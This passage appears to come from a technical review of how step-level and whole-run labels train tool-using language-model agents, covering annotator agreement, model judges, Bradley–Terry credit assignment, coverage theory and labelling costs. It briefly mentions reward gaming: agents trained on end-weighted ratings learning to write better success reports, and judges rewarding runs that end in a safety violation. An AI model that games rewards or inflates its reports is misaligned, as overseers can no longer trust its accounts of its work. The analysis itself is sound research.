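If training gave every step the label of its run, it would wrongly reward one in seven steps in the successful HotpotQA runs and wrongly penalise nearly two-thirds of the steps in the failed BFCL runs. In failed HotpotQA and GAIA runs, the first error often comes at the first step, for example a badly formatted tool call, whereas in failed τ²-Bench runs it tends to come later, when the agent breaks a policy or misunderstands a new request.

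The share of correct steps can also be misleading. Qwen3-4B succeeded least often of the five models but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make more errors. Suppose two agents each take three correct steps and then misread a result. One stops there with a wrong answer, so 75% of its steps are correct. The other builds on the mistake for eight more steps, which are all rated −1, and ends up with 25%. Both failed because of the same error, and the second agent at least had a chance to notice it. Fan and colleagues therefore also compare the position of the first error, which later steps cannot change.

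### Finding the decisive error

Someone repairing an agent usually wants to know which mistake made the run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as *decisive* if the failed run would have succeeded with that action corrected, the earlier steps unchanged, and everything afterward done correctly. If several errors pass this test, the earliest is the decisive one. Three experts applied the definition to 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations, and they settled these cases by discussion.

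Taken literally, the definition always applies to the first mistake, however trivial, because if that mistake is corrected and no others follow, the run has no mistakes. In the headphones example, it would apply to the repeated request at step 3, although the agent recovered from that immediately and the misread date at step 5 caused the wrong refund. Annotators therefore have to decide which mistakes mattered.

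In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error, the earliest one responsible for the failure. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 205, and 104 lasted until the end. The remaining 22 stayed uncorrected but made no difference, as when an agent miscounted four search results as two and never used the count. Labelling only the first error, which worked well in mathematics, would often mark a mistake that the agent later fixed.

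*TrajAudit* (2026) partly replaces the thought experiment with a real one. Its annotators located the decisive error in runs of coding agents, wrote a corrected version of that step without looking at the reference solution, and let the agent continue from there. If the agent then succeeds, the marked step probably contributed to the original failure, though it need not be the only cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the *origin*, the earliest point where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. Two careful annotators can therefore choose different steps if one looks for the origin and the other looks for the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

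### How well people agree

In the study by Fan and colleagues, two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement on about 53% of the steps, largely because most steps are correct. Because of the error-propagation rule, annotators who choose the same first error will tend to agree on the dependent steps after it, while those who choose different ones may disagree about several steps at once.

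Annotators could see the official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, because pilot studies had shown that GAIA and τ²-Bench runs were difficult to label consistently. The final labels matched those of the three models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the annotators did not simply copy the suggestions. To check for bias, a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.06% of the steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier. But a small bias towards the models' answers could also explain the five-point drop in agreement, so the check limits how large the bias could be but does not rule it out.

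People agree more readily on a narrower question. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, showed annotators conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, such as a share price. After some time, the user asks a related question, and the annotator decides whether the agent should call a tool again or answer directly. At least five people judged each case, and Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.857. However, the team dropped almost half the cases because their average answer was uncertain, keeping 3,016 of 5,592, so the alpha may describe only the clear cases that remained.

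The table below compares the studies that report agreement between independent annotators. They use different statistics and tasks, so small differences mean little.

| What annotators decided | Study | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which step was critical, customer service | Qi and colleagues | 0.91 |
| Whether to call a tool or answer directly | Cheng and colleagues | 0.86 |
| Which step was decisive, coding | *TrajAudit* | 0.78 |
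| Whether each step was correct, neutral or wrong | Fan and colleagues | 0.77 |
| Which step was critical, long coding runs | Qi and colleagues | 0.67 |
| Whether the run achieved the user's goal | Rosset and colleagues | 0.53–0.57 |
| Whether the agent carried out the task well | Rosset and colleagues | 0.36–0.45 |

The length of a run seems to matter. The customer-service runs that Qi and colleagues used averaged 29 steps, and the coding runs averaged 120. The number of agents may matter too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which covers multi-agent systems, annotators agreed more on which agent was responsible (an alpha of 0.72) than on which step was (0.64).

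The table doesn't show that steps are easier to judge than whole runs, because the annotators in the last two rows had no official solutions or suggested labels. Those two rows are also the only ones in which the same people judged both the result and the conduct of the same runs, and they agreed with each other more about the result. Their conduct score covered the whole run, though, so this comparison doesn't directly test step labels either.

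People also miss failures. After judging a run, Rosset's annotators read the automated verifier's reasoning and could reconsider. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the result, nearly always from success to failure, because the verifier had detected something they had overlooked.

High agreement figures sometimes come from having reviewers check existing labels, which is a weaker test because they may accept a label without working out the answer themselves. In *TRAIL*, reviewers went through part of the annotations and changed 5.63% of the entries for coding runs and 5.31% for web research, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found that annotators of the same data sometimes placed related errors in the tool's output and sometimes in the model's message, and that some of their explanations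 contradicted the text they had marked.

### Models as step raters

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models against their human labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, matched 81.6% of the step labels. A judge that approved every step would have matched about 60%, the share of steps labeled correct.

Finding the first error was harder. The same model got it right in 65.8% of runs, counting runs where it correctly found no error. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' accuracy on the first error fell by 11 to 22 points, while their accuracy on step labels fell by only 4 to 13. The strongest proprietary and open models were both biased towards approving steps, and when they mislabelled a neutral step they often marked it correct. Training a model on 800 of the human-labelled runs raised its agreement with the human step labels on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

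Approval bias is hard to see in overall accuracy when errors are rare. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a human label for every step of 278 computer-use runs, and only about 500 of the 5,634 steps were wrong. A judge that approved every step would be right 91% of the time and find no errors. The judge that did best on the wrong steps found 43.0% of them, and only 48.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept runs that were hard for their own system to judge, so judges would probably do better on ordinary runs. An annotator checked each label twice, but the team reports no independent second labelling.

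Models have improved at locating the decisive error, mostly in shorter runs. In 2025, the best method tested by Zhang, Yin and colleagues found the exact step in 14.2% of cases. A year later, Qi and colleagues asked seven newer models to find the critical error without special tools. The best result was 52.5% on customer-service runs but only 17.4% on long coding runs. Their own system, which tracks whether the agent repairs each error or the error affects the final result, reached 24.4% on the coding runs. Giving agents advice based on these imperfect diagnoses before a second attempt at the same task improved their success by 10.8% on average.

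Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help to choose among finished runs. Agents made eight attempts at each GAIA question. An evaluator model predicted whether each attempt had succeeded and labelled its steps. The simplest method chose the first attempt with a prediction of success. The combined method used the step labels to choose among all the attempts with that prediction.

| Evaluator | Predicted success only | Share of good steps only | Combined |
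|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |

The combined method was better than predicted success alone with every evaluator, though the gains varied widely. With the plain Qwen model, the step labels alone did better than the combined method. A majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no evaluator, got 49.1%, and only three of the five evaluators beat it. A perfect selector would have got 77.4%. If the test had 53 questions, which fits all of these percentages, adding the step labels gave the best evaluator four more correct answers, and Gemini and plain DeepSeek one more each.

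The best result also depended on carrying errors forward. When the evaluators rated each step independently, DeepSeek with reasoning fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini from 58.5% to 52.8%, while DeepSeek without reasoning rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that carrying errors forward helps only if the evaluator can reliably tell which later steps depend on an error.

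## How judgements of whole trajectories become credit for single steps

A rater who compares two whole runs doesn't rate individual steps. For the agent to learn which of its actions helped, the developer has to infer step rewards afterwards by finding values that would explain the raters' choices. Developers usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues applied to very short clips. In a run with dozens of tool calls, the developer has to explain each choice using rewards for far more steps.

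### One choice, several unknowns

Let r be the reward of a step and R the total over a run. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two totals, so the share of raters who choose each run shows how large that difference is:

R(A) − R(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B).

During reward model training, each comparison pushes up the rewards of all steps in the chosen run equally, including any mistakes, and pushes down the rewards of all steps in the other run. Steps end up with different rewards only because they occur in different combinations across many comparisons.

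Here is the date parser again, with runs of three steps and invented votes.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read the issue | Test four formats | Rewrite the parser |
| B | Read the issue | Test one format | Patch the parser |
| C | Read the issue | Test four formats | Patch the parser |
| D | Read the issue | Test one format | Rewrite the parser |

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 88 choose A. The formula puts the difference between the totals at ln(88/12), or about 2 points. Both runs begin by reading the issue, so the value of that step cancels out, which leaves

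[r(four formats) − r(one format)] + [r(rewrite) − r(patch)] = 2.

The broader tests could account for both points, or the rewrite could. The tests could also add 5 points while the rewrite subtracts 3. All of these solutions predict the votes equally well, but depending on which one is used for training, the agent could learn either to rewrite code or to avoid rewriting it.

Runs A and C differ only in the last step. If 62 of 100 raters choose A over C, the reward for rewriting is ln(62/38), or about half a point, higher than the reward for patching. That leaves 1.5 points for the broader tests. If these rewards are right, run D should get 62% of the votes against B. If it gets only 40%, perhaps because a rewrite is risky without broad tests, no set of step rewards fits all the votes, because a sum of separate step rewards can't represent an interaction between steps.

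Few data sets have 100 votes on one pair. The reward model usually gets one vote per pair and has to match similar steps across different runs. If the agent always rewrites the parser after testing four formats, no number of comparisons among its own runs will separate the effects of the two steps.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many votes are collected. Adding a point to every step raises all four totals by three and changes no prediction. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a shift shared by all runs does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of the agent's options unchanged. But if the agent decides when to stop, an extra point per step adds 20 points to a 20-step run and only 10 to a 10-step run, which gives the agent a reason to take more steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022),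 in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, study comparisons between clips of equal length, which can't reveal such a shift. They prove that when runs can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons of this kind may not identify the right rewards under the summed-reward model. Comparing complete runs of different lengths would expose the shift.

The same proof of failure applies if raters never make mistakes. If all 100 raters had chosen A over B, the votes would have shown that A is better but not by how much, so some disagreement is useful.

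### Do people add up the steps?

The formula assumes that a rater's choice depends on the sum of the step rewards, plus noise. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions, which they call *regret*. Let V be the best total still obtainable from a given state. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)].

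In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall just before the crash, and another shows a car that was about to crash escaping with a scrape. Suppose the car loses 1 point for a scrape and 50 for a crash. The first clip has a sum of 0, because the penalty hasn't happened yet, and the second has a sum of −1, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first. The first clip has a regret of 50, because the car started out safe and can no longer avoid the crash. The second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best result still possible. When people chose between clips from a simple grid-world game, regret predicted their choices better than the sum did, and the rewards learned using regret led to behaviour that better matched people's preferences.

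The two models agree when both runs start from the same state, continue to the end and involve no chance. Comparing whole runs of the same task therefore removes much of the problem with clips, but chance can still affect an agent's results. An agent that guesses a customer's address and happens to be right can get the same total as one that looked it up. A rater would mark the guess down if judging the decision, but not if judging the result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface, so the instructions should specify whether to judge decisions or results.

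Raters may also give some steps more weight than others. In an appendix, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) cites the peak–end rule from psychology, by which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moments and its end. To reduce this effect, the study let raters watch looping replays for as long as they liked.

Studies of chatbots disagree on whether early or late turns matter more to users' overall judgement. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), success in the final turn affected users' overall impression more than the turns before it. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that the early turns mattered more. Psychologists have documented both effects, as Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Evaluation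 of Conversations is an Open Problem*, and the latest information has a stronger influence when people give their judgement immediately.

The average rating of a conversation's turns can also be a poor measure of the conversation as a whole. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) includes a failed attempt to book a cab in which the turns had an average rating of 3.7, but the whole conversation was rated 1.0.

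None of these chatbot studies involved long runs of tool calls, so we don't know how much raters overweight the end of an agent's trajectory. If they count the last step three times, a reward model that assumes they simply add up the steps will give that step about three times the reward it should get. An agent's last step is often its own report of success, so training on these rewards would teach the agent to write better reports.

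### Whole conversations against single turns

Shani and colleagues argue for judging whole conversations, and they tested this in a simulated classroom where one language model teaches a topic to another, which plays a student with particular learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences. For single-turn labels, it chose between two possible replies by their likely effect on the conversation. For conversation labels, it chose between two finished lessons. The experiment therefore shows which kind of label worked better with a model judge, but it did not test human raters.

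Both kinds of label were then used for the same kind of training, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Gemini Ultra chose the teacher trained on whole conversations over the single-turn teacher in 54.8% of pairings when the models had 770 million parameters, and in 82% when they had 3 billion. A separate method, which compares the agent's conversations directly and needs no reward model, won 72.3% and 95.1% of pairings against the single-turn teacher. Those figures combine the effects of the labels and the algorithm.

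Single-turn labels might lose simply because the judge can't foresee what follows a reply. To test this, Shani and colleagues played both replies out to the end of the lesson before the judge chose between them. With a smaller model judging the results, the conversation-trained teacher still won 59% of pairings, compared with 60% without the playouts. They suggest that estimates based on playouts become biased during training, because the playouts show how an earlier version of the agent would have continued.

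In a second task, the agent sold cars to a simulated customer. Agents that learned only which of two conversations had the better sale price did almost as well as agents that learned from the price itself, scoring 57.1 against 58.4. But the preferences came from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the data matched the model's assumptions exactly.

Smith and colleagues compared ways of using human raters to tell two models apart, and found no single best method. Crowdworkers chatted with models for six turns each, or compared finished conversations. Comparing whole conversations worked best when differences emerged only after several turns. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked better when the models clearly differed in how well they responded to the context. The researchers did not train anything on these judgements.

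### What the theory guarantees

A reward model can get the summed reward for a run right while misjudging single steps. Suppose it overrates writing tests by 5 points and underrates rewriting code by 5. The errors cancel in runs that contain both steps, but an agent that writes tests and never rewrites anything gets 5 points too many. Jia and colleagues prove that under certain conditions such errors can't do much harm.

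The method starts from n recorded runs, each with its total reward. A simple procedure finds the step rewards whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, and any standard algorithm can then use these step rewards as if people had supplied them. How well this works depends on *coverage*, meaning how often the recorded runs contain what a new agent will do.

Coverage of steps is much easier to get than coverage of whole runs. Imagine ten steps with two options each. The recorded agent chose at random, and the new agent always takes the better option. The new agent takes each of those options twice as often as the recorded agent did, so the coverage ratio for steps is C = 2. The new agent's complete run is one that the recorded agent produced once in 1,024 attempts, so the ratio for whole runs is 1,024. Earlier analyses of learning from totals had mostly depended on the ratio for whole runs,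 which grows exponentially with the horizon. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for steps is enough. The error in the estimated value of the new agent is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ) / n),

where M is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and the horizon enters only as a power.

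The proof relies on runs that pass through the same state. Suppose many runs reach the same version of a program, and how they got there does not affect what follows. Any beginning can then be followed by any ending. If the model's errors on the beginnings varied widely, some would be followed by endings whose errors did not cancel them, and the totals would be wrong. Since the fitted totals are nearly right, the errors before a frequently visited state must be nearly constant across runs, and so must the errors after it.

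The result extends to comparisons, with an extra factor of V × exp(2V), where V is the range of possible totals. The factor is about 7 for a range of 1 and about 110,000 for a range of 5. It grows this quickly because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a run that is 5 points better wins 99.3% of comparisons and one that is 8 points better wins 99.97%, so telling these gaps apart takes many votes. Comparisons between runs of similar quality give more information about the size of the gap.

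Jia and colleagues also prove that step labels from rollouts can produce a poor agent if the reward for a step is the expected result after it. The safe choice is the *advantage*, which is the expected result after the action minus the expected result before it. If an agent with a 90% chance of success rereads a file and learns nothing, the first method rewards the step with 0.9, while the advantage is 0.

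Ren and Xie worked out how much is lost when each run is labelled with its total reward instead of a reward for each step. Among the step rewards that fit the labels, their pessimistic algorithm favours those that make the current agent score poorly, then improves the agent against them. As a result, the recorded runs need to cover only what the best agent would do. For runs of H steps, with each step worth between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs to get within ε of the best total if coverage is held constant, and no method can do better in general.

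With step rewards, the known minimum is on the order of H³/ε². Ren and Xie therefore conclude that learning from totals takes about H times as much data, which matters for a labelling budget. Their hardest case is a fixed chain of steps with two actions each. The agent has nothing to learn about its surroundings, so all the difficulty comes from compressing H rewards into one label. For comparisons, the dependence on H is the same, apart from constants that reflect how raters choose.

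### When one wrong step spoils the run

The guarantees are much weaker if a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that learning may then take on the order of 2^H runs, even with good coverage of steps and no randomness. The problem is like opening a combination lock with 20 two-position dials. A random attempt works about one time in a million. An attempt with 19 correct dials fails just like one with none, so nearly all the outcome labels are useless. With step labels, one attempt would be enough, because each wrong dial has only one other position.

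This worst case arises only when recorded runs almost never succeed. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes 36% of its runs, and each success shows that all 20 steps were right. Outcome labels are therefore most wasteful early in training on a hard task, before the agent begins to succeed.

Learning from outcome labels can take exponentially many runs even when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect new runs as they learn, and constructs a two-step problem where this happens. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward if the agent gets outcome labels, but roughly with the square of that number if it gets step rewards. The paper also proves that for problems with good coverage, a polynomial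 number of runs is enough with outcome labels, and that the same holds for comparisons.

Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to the totals and then exploring with it can fail, however many runs the agent makes. The agent can get stuck in a region where its runs no longer provide the information needed to correct the model. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the estimates of future reward together.

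### Which assumptions fail for agents

The proof by Jia and colleagues requires different runs to reach the same state, which seldom happens with language agents. Two agents may produce identical code, but each has a different history of messages and tool results, which affects what it does next. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the state contains all the text so far, coverage of steps becomes as demanding as coverage of whole runs. In the ten-step example, C would rise from 2 to 1,024. Ren and Xie mention looser definitions of coverage that count only the differences the learner's models can detect. A reward model that treats similar histories alike could learn from far fewer runs, but the guarantee would then depend on whether it groups the right histories.

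Coverage also fails when the agent takes an action that no recorded run contains, such as an unexpected shortcut it finds during training. The ratio for that action is infinite, and the guarantee does not apply to it.

Additivity, the assumption that a trajectory's value is the sum of its steps' values, is doubtful for many agent tasks. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the customer gets little benefit from the nine steps it did correctly. Additivity is a fair approximation for other tasks, such as answering a series of unrelated questions, where each answer has its own value.

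The proofs also assume that the average label equals the true total reward, and that the model can represent the true rewards. Random mistakes by raters average out, but consistent bias does not, and Rosset's annotators tended to overlook failures. The second assumption can fail when a rater cares about something missing from the log, such as whether an email offended its recipient.

The theory shows that a trajectory's total reward can contain enough information to recover the reward for each step, so credit assignment isn't necessarily hopeless just because labels are sparse. Only training can provide evidence that a particular agent's labels meet the theory's conditions.

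### Step rewards from ranked runs

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces iStar, which derives a reward for each action from ranked runs.

1. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and a program or model scores the results.
2. The method pairs better attempts with worse ones.
3. A second language model learns to make the better attempts more probable, relative to the agent's previous version, and the worse ones less probable.
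4. Each action gets the reward β × ln(p/q), where p is its probability under the second model, q is its probability under the agent's previous version, and β sets the scale.
5. The agent learns from a weighted combination of the run's score and the step's reward.

Suppose the agent's previous version had a 10% probability of opening a product page, and the second model has a 30% probability. With β = 0.1, the step gets a reward of 0.1 × ln(3), or about 0.11. If the probability had fallen from 20% to 10%, the reward would be about −0.07. The probability of a run's actions is the product of their probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Learning from ranked runs in this way is therefore equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a reward for each step.

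Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated online store, and on a box-pushing puzzle game. In the most direct comparison, they added it to RLOO, an algorithm that otherwise uses only the result of each run, and success rose from 77.4% to 86.5% in the store and from 86.3% to 91.7% in the game. The untrained model succeeded 21.5% of the time in the store, so training on results alone accounts for most of the improvement there. They also tested iStar on open-ended social role-play, where no program can check the result, so a model scored the runs. iStar raised goal completion by up to 14% when the agent talked to itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. No people ranked any of the runs, so these gains show that the derivation works with consistent rankings, but human rankings might be noisier.

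An alternative, GiGPO, compares actions taken from identical states. It did well in the store, with an 84.1% success rate, but Liu and colleagues note that identical states are rare in open-ended language tasks. The same difficulty weakens the theoretical guarantee.

### Comparing groups of steps

Segments of a run are a compromise between single actions and the whole run. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fetching an apple from a fridge. The agent walks to the fridge, opens it and takes the apple, and none of these actions is worth much without the others. The paper's method, Hierarchical Preference Learning, trains on three kinds of preferences at once: between whole runs, between groups of steps and between single steps.

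The method uses a language model to divide each expert run into groups of steps that serve a common purpose. For each group, the agent being trained produces its own sequence of the same length from the same starting point, and the method treats the expert's version as the better one. Everything before the group is identical, so this is the controlled comparison between runs A and C on a larger scale.

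Rollouts are then used to estimate how much better the expert's group of steps is. For the same total number of rollouts, larger groups make these estimates more reliable. With 60 rollouts for a 12-step run, each step gets five. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from five rollouts has a typical error of 22 percentage points. If the steps are split into four groups of three, each group gets 15 rollouts and the typical error falls to 13 points. However, the estimates then don't show which step within a group mattered.

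Training begins with short groups in which the expert is clearly better, then adds longer groups and groups in which the expert's advantage is smaller. Gao, Sun and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three sets of long tasks, and they found this ordering crucial for handling both simple and complex tasks. The preferences again came from expert runs and automatic scores, not from raters.

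*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) also splits a preference between whole runs into several smaller preferences. It compares the two runs at matching intermediate points. This requires first working out which points match, because runs differ in length and step order. It ranks whole runs first by whether the result is correct, then by how few tool calls and steps they use.

### How well judges compare long runs

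All of these methods depend on someone choosing the better run, and a wrong choice pushes the reward of every step in the wrong direction. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test of the ability to choose the better run. It contains 1,171 pairs of tool-using runs, with the same task and tools within each pair. Many of the worse runs are near misses, such as a run whose plan ignores a change the user made halfway through.

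A panel of language models supplied the reference answers, and people checked a sample of 291 pairs. Two annotators working independently reached a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 for complex planning and 0.86 for refusals of unsafe requests. Rosset's annotators, who judged single runs, had lower agreement, from 0.36 to 0.57. But Wang, Hu and colleagues had discarded pairs on which the panel remained undecided, and their annotators had a detailed rubric for each type of task, so the higher agreement may not be due to judging pairs instead of single runs.

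This agreement suggests that model judges could do much better than they did. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the better run, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Hard planning over several turns | Recovery from errors | Safety refusals | Missing or irrelevant tools | Average over all seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 70.0% |
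| Inf-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.5% | 67.3% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% | 68.5% |

The averages are almost equal, but scores differ widely between categories. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did no better than guessing on hard planning, where it scored 45.8%. That category has only 73 pairs, so the score is not reliably below 50%. Newer models have overtaken these judges and may compare runs better.

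Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for judges that read both runs together, probably because they had twice as much text to handle, and more gradually for reward models that score one run at a time.

Some of the judges' errors were systematic. They often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly, and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. They also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a run if the earlier turns had gone well. Training on such judgements would reward every step of that run, including the violation.

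### Comparing only runs that succeeded

When one run succeeds and the other fails, raters usually choose based on the result, and their views on how the agent worked have little effect. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removes this effect by comparing only successful runs of the same task. Its agents book rides in Chinese for simulated users. A panel of three language models classifies runs as successful or not, and people then choose the more efficient of two successful runs.

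The team counts how many more tool calls and messages to the user each run used than human agents typically needed for that task. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model with two unknowns, the penalty for an extra tool call and the penalty for an extra message. Based on 320 votes on 44 tasks, the estimated penalties are 0.12 points per extra call and 0.24 per extra message. A run with four extra calls therefore loses 0.49 points and one with three extra messages loses 0.73, so the model predicts that 56% of raters would choose the run with the extra calls.

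On 14 new tasks, the model predicted 78.7% of the choices. It was right 90.6% of the time when the runs differed in the number of extra messages, although this fell to 58.3% for differences of three or fewer. When only the number of extra tool calls differed, it was right half the time, because the rater chose the run with fewer calls in 11 cases and the run with more in the other 11. The samples are small, and most of the votes came from one person.

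A second annotator judged 23 pairs in which only the tool calls differed and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them, so the even split doesn't mean that the first annotator chose at random. The annotators could read what each call was for, whereas the model had only the counts. For example, checking the travel time to several pickup points might save the user a long walk, while searching again for an address the user has already given achieves nothing, but each adds one call to the total.

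## What the labels cost

Step labels can let an agent learn from fewer runs, but someone has to judge every step. Whether step labels save money depends mainly on whether the rater would have to read the whole run anyway.

### Reading time and judging time

The human time that goes into labelling one run is roughly

K × (T + J × t),

where K is the number of raters, T is the time a rater takes to understand the task and read the run, J is the number of judgements and t is the time for each judgement.

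Suppose a run has 50 steps and each takes 30 seconds to read, so reading the whole run takes 25 minutes. Rating a step takes another six seconds, and giving a verdict on the whole run takes one minute. Rating every step then takes 30 minutes in total and giving a single verdict takes 26, so collecting 50 labels takes only 15% more time than collecting one. Reading and comparing two such runs takes 51 minutes. But if the rater can check the result in two minutes without reading the run, for example by trying a repaired date parser on a few dates, rating every step takes 15 times as long as checking the result.

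Christiano and colleagues noticed a similar pattern with video clips. Raters needed a while to understand what was happening in very short clips, and for longer clips the rating time grew roughly in proportion to length. Comparing longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame.

### Measured hours

Judging whole runs can take a lot of time. For *OSReward* (2026), Sun, Cheng and colleagues had people judge whether agents had completed tasks on computers and phones, in runs of up to 100 steps. The annotators read every screenshot, thought and action, and wrote down their reasons. Three people judged each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. The work took about 800 hours for a final set of 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes per run. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) used a similar interface for 1,302 runs by web agents. Annotators saw every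 step and then answered a few questions about success, side effects and repetition.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues spent 84.3 hours finding the decisive error in each of 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run for a single step label and its explanation. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, the experts sometimes had to visit the same sites to check whether the information was there.

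Deshpande and colleagues had annotators review every model call and tool call in a run and describe each error. The annotators spent 30 minutes on each web-research run, which averaged about 8 logged operations, and 40 minutes on each coding run, which averaged about 33. The coding runs had about four times as many operations but took only a third longer to annotate, so much of the time may go into understanding the task, although the two kinds of task also differ in other ways. The annotators also gave each run four overall scores, such as how well the agent had planned, so one reading produced both step-level and episode-level labels. They did not check the agent's claims against outside sources, which would have taken longer.

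| Study | What people judged | Total human time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the run succeeded | 47 minutes |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Which step was decisive | 27 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues, web research | Every error, with four rounds of checks | 110 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues, coding | Every error, with four rounds of checks | 120 minutes |

Much of the difference comes from the number of people involved. Each of Sun's three annotators spent less than 16 minutes on an average run, while each round of checks by Deshpande's reviewers added 20 minutes.

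*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) converts labelling time into money at $20 an hour. It estimates $38 per run for Deshpande's labels and $9.20 per run for those of Zhang, Yin and colleagues. For comparison, it cites a data set in which OpenAI's o1 model labelled the types of failure for an average of $1.80 per run, excluding the cost of human checks.

Spending more doesn't guarantee consistent labels. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* points out that Deshpande's error categories overlap. An annotator has to choose between "the system deviated from the task" and "failed to perform the task provided", even though both often describe the same mistake.

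### When the first error comes free

Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, finding the first error takes a rater about as much work as judging the whole solution, because both require looking for mistakes. A program can check the answers to most of the competition problems they used, but they expect this to be less common in more complex fields.

The argument fails when someone can check the agent's result directly. If a program can run hidden tests on the agent's code or look up whether a refund went through, an outcome label takes almost no effort, so the step labels must be worth all the time a rater spends reading. The argument also fails when agents can recover from mistakes, because a rater who finds an error at step 3 still has to read on to learn whether the run succeeded.

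Checking only the result may not be enough. The desktop tasks in *CUARewardBench* came with scripts that test for success, but the team still had people judge the runs and look for unintended changes that someone would have to undo. Sun and colleagues counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it through its environment. A rater can't apply that rule without reading how the agent got the answer. Outcome labels are therefore cheapest when raters ignore the agent's conduct, but ignoring it also makes the labels easier to game.

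### A budget for a 50-step task

Ren and Xie give worst-case rates on the order of H⁴/ε² runs with outcome labels and at least H³/ε² with step rewards, where H is the number of steps and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best total reward. Step rewards can therefore reduce the number of runs by at most a factor of about H, ignoring constants and logarithms.

If the saving is the full factor of 50 and 1,000 runs are enough with step labels, outcome labels would require 50,000 runs. Both schemes would need 50,000 labels, because each of the 1,000 step-labeled runs needs 50. The difference in labeling cost therefore depends on the price per label. The table uses the invented times from above and a rate of $20 an hour.

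| Labelling method | Runs | Human time per run | Total hours | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person rates every step | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 500 | $10,000 |
| A person reads the run and gives one verdict | 50,000 | 26 minutes | 21,667 | $433,000 |
| A person checks only the result | 50,000 | 2 minutes | 1,667 | $33,000 |
| A program checks the result | 50,000 | None | 0 | $0 |

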